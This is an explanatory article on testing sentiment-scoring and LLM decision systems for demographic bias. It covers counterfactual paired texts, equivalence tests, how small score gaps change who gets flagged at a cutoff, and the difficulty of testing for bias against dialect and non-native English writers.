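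The study closest to a working product is *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). The researchers edited 3,000 real call center transcripts and asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions about the agent's performance, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the answers changed. Each figure is an average over 13 kinds of edit, including changes to the agent's politeness and past ratings, so it doesn't measure demographic bias alone. The researchers work for Observe.AI, a company in this business.

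### The same pair in a different prompt

The instructions around a pair can change the result even if the pair stays the same. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job applicants, varying the applicant's race and gender. In a simple setting with an instruction to avoid bias, four open-weight models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture raised the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 points to 11.

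GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever the added context produced a bias, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

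These were hiring decisions, and the effect on sentiment labels could be smaller. But a company that uses a language model to label messages usually adds its own context to the prompt, such as product names, label definitions and worked examples. The company should test its system with that full prompt, because a test with a bare instruction may miss a bias that the added context brings out.

*When Names Change Verdicts* reports a similar contrast for criminal justice decisions. GPT-5.2 changed its answers more often on cases built from real criminal records than a pool of 11 models did on invented cases. But both the models and the cases differed, so this is weak evidence that realistic cases reveal more bias.

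### How much does a difference of 0.03 matter?

The average gaps that Kiritchenko and Mohammad found were at most 3% of the score range, which is also the threshold that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call arbitrary. Gaps that small can still matter in practice.

Suppose a company scores customers' messages about its staff, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It sends every message that scores below 0.05 to a supervisor, which is 5% of them. If the system lowers the score of every message about a woman by 0.03, those that would have scored between 0.05 and 0.08 also go to the supervisor. The share of messages about women that it sends rises from 5% to 8%, though their average score falls only from 0.50 to about 0.47.

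The effect depends on where the company puts the cutoff:

| Messages sent to a supervisor | About men | About women | Women's share divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 4.0 |
| Scores below 0.05 | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Scores below 0.50 | 50% | 53% | 1.06 |

The same shift quadruples the share of messages about women that the strictest rule catches and hardly changes the share that the loosest rule catches. Real scores are rarely spread so evenly. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, a cutoff that caught 5% of the messages about men would catch about 7.4% of those about women.

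The supervisor may have time for only 5% of all messages. If half the messages are about women, the company has to lower the cutoff to 0.035, which catches 6.5% of the messages about women and 3.5% of those about men. The bias against women also reduces the number of complaints about men that the supervisor sees.

A larger average gap can cause less harm in this system. Suppose the system lowers the score by 0.10 only for messages about women that would otherwise have scored above 0.50. The average score for all messages about women falls by 0.05, but no additional messages go to the supervisor. The company can measure a gap's practical effect by applying its own rule to both versions of each message and counting how many decisions change, and in which direction.

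### Portrayal and allocation

The supervisor example is a case of allocational harm. If supervisors use the messages in appraisals, women will be judged on more complaints than men whose customers wrote the same things. In other systems, a low score may help someone, for example by moving a customer's request for help up the queue.

Representational harm, which concerns how a group is portrayed, can occur without a cutoff. Suppose a media monitoring company publishes the average sentiment of news about immigrants. A consistent error of −0.03 makes the coverage look more hostile than it is, and averaging over more articles doesn't remove it. The signed mean difference is the natural measure here because the published figure is an average.

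Allocational harm can occur even if the signed mean is zero. Suppose the system lowers the scores of half the messages about women by 0.10 and raises the scores of the other half by 0.10. With a cutoff of 0.05, 15% of the first half and none of the second half now go to the supervisor, so the overall share rises from 5% to 7.5%. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues include this kind of instability among the causes of allocational harm.

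### Do test scores predict bias in applications?

No published study seems to trace a gap in sentiment scores between paired sentences to its effect on people. Researchers have studied an earlier step, how associations inside a model relate to bias in its behavior.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, made word embeddings more or less biased and used them to build systems that either detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun refers to. The standard bias score for embeddings did not reliably correlate with bias in the finished systems. A few combinations of task, language and method had moderately high correlations, but most had none or a negative one.

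*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words to measure both kinds of bias. It found moderate to high correlations for the pronoun task but little or no correlation for hate speech. A mismatch between the words in the two tests may therefore explain some of the earlier failures.

The choice of text can make a similar difference. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) compared gender bias inside language models with their bias when guessing people's occupations from biographies. The measure of internal bias accounted for 57% of the variation in the bias of the guesses when it also used the biographies, but under 3% when it used sentences from a different dataset. This is another reason to test a system on texts like those it will process.

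In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested what eight newer models associate with Chilean surnames and whether the surnames change how they score applicants. The models first estimated the social status of people with different surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated high status 62 percentage points more probable for surnames linked to the elite than for common surnames. The models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with the same evidence for each surname. Gemini's scores were practically the same for elite and common surnames.

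Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the two could still be related. The study does show that a strong association can exist without a noticeable effect on decisions.

A counterfactual sentiment test is closer to real use than these internal measures because it examines the system's actual score. It still does not show what someone does with that score.

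### What a result of zero means

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that their tests can detect the biases they were designed to measure but cannot rule out others. A system could get a perfect result on their corpus and still harm the same groups.

A result near zero may also be too imprecise to be reassuring. Abdullah X checked for this with an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses the largest acceptable difference, here 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the difference is reliably above the lower limit and below the upper one. Five of the eight models passed. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano showed no significant advantage for elite surnames, but their results were too imprecise to pass.

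For a sentiment system, the limit can be based on how the system is used. In the supervisor example, each 0.01 taken off women's scores sends another 1% of the messages about them to the supervisor. If the company will accept at most one extra percentage point, the limit is 0.01. Suppose the measured mean difference is 0.002. With a standard error of 0.002, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.001 to 0.005, which is within the limit. With a standard error of 0.008, it runs from about −0.011 to 0.015, which extends beyond the limit, so the result is inconclusive. In both cases, a conventional test would show no significant difference.

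Even a precisely measured difference of zero between two groups can miss an effect that both groups share. Qwen 3.7 Max passed the equivalence test for elite and common surnames, but it scored both groups about 3 points lower than applicants with no name.

The warning also applies to measures of bias in embeddings. According to *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, systems built from embeddings with a bias score of zero still had an F1 gap of around 0.1 on the pronoun task.

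### Bias against the writer

These tests can miss some kinds of bias, most clearly bias against the person who wrote the text. A customer who writes "I been waiting three weeks" mentions nobody else, so there is no word like "boy" to change to "girl". A system could treat every mentioned person alike and still misread this customer's dialect. For example, the emotion model that Dorn and colleagues studied found anger far too often in African American Vernacular English.

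In *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis*, Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa tried to build a counterfactual test for writers who are not native English speakers. They relied on earlier evidence that people writing in English tend to prefer cognates, words that resemble words in their own language. For example, a French speaker is more likely to write "fatigue" and a German speaker "weariness". They paired cognates with synonyms and put both into the sentence "Talking about [object] made me feel [emotion word]". The resulting Cognate Equity Evaluation Corpus has 292 French pairs, 32 Spanish and 45 Italian, each combined with 40 emotion words.

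Four tools that use word lists scored the sentences. SentimentR gave different scores to the two words in 133 of the French pairs, while TextBlob's positive-to-negative score differed for only 19. No tool showed a significant difference for Italian, and none could have, because none of the words in the Italian pairs appeared in any of the tools' word lists. The result doesn't show how the tools treat other words that Italians use.

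The French result also doesn't directly measure bias against French writers, because native English speakers use these words too. Suppose French speakers choose "fatigue" 80% of the time and native English speakers 50%, and that the word lowers the score by 0.10. The average gap between the two groups' sentences would then be 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. Zhiltsova and colleagues checked that French speakers on Reddit used the cognates, but they didn't score those posts. Different scores may also be correct for some word pairs, such as "deficit" and "shortage".

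They then corrected the tools by giving each cognate the same value as its synonym, and reran the test with the same pairs. The differences for Spanish disappeared. Since the correction had made the values of those words equal, this confirms that it worked for the words on the list, but not that the tools now treat Spanish speakers' writing fairly.

### Why dialect is a harder edit

Rewriting a message in another dialect can change its grammar, spelling, vocabulary, length and meaning all at once, whereas replacing "weariness" with "fatigue" changes one word. In African American Vernacular English, "My manager be ignoring me" means that the manager does it regularly. "My manager is ignoring me" loses that meaning, and "My manager always ignores me" adds a word that could make the complaint sound stronger. If a system scores these versions differently, it may be responding correctly to the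 difference in meaning.

The translator may also correct typing errors or remove slang and repeated letters, so the comparison mixes the effect of dialect with that of formality. A third version in informal standard English would help to separate them. In an invented example, the dialect version has a valence of 0.30, the informal standard version 0.34 and the formal standard version 0.42. Of the 0.12 gap between the dialect and formal versions, 0.08 is then due to formality and 0.04 to dialect.

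*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that labels changed between dialect and standard versions of tweets, but the two versions may not have meant the same thing. Texts written by a language model can differ in unintended ways even when dialect is not involved. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios that a language model wrote about people of different ages, races and genders. Other content in the scenarios varied systematically with those attributes, and the texts contained thousands of spelling and grammar errors. A difference in decisions could therefore come from the model that wrote the scenarios rather than the model being tested.

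Mayilvaghanan and colleagues made smaller changes to their call transcripts, such as adding a few Spanish words or "Inshallah" to what the agent said. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to check that each edited transcript kept its meaning, and discarded those that failed. Small insertions are easier to check than a full rewrite, but they cover only a little of how a person speaks. A researcher studying dialect could change one feature at a time, for example by comparing "He late again" with "He's late again". This would isolate the effect of the missing verb, but a system might handle that change well and still misread a message that combines several features.

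Instead of rewriting messages, researchers can compare the system's accuracy on messages by different groups of writers, as Dorn and colleagues did. This comparison includes errors on expressions that have no close equivalent in standard English, but it doesn't show that dialect caused any gap in accuracy.
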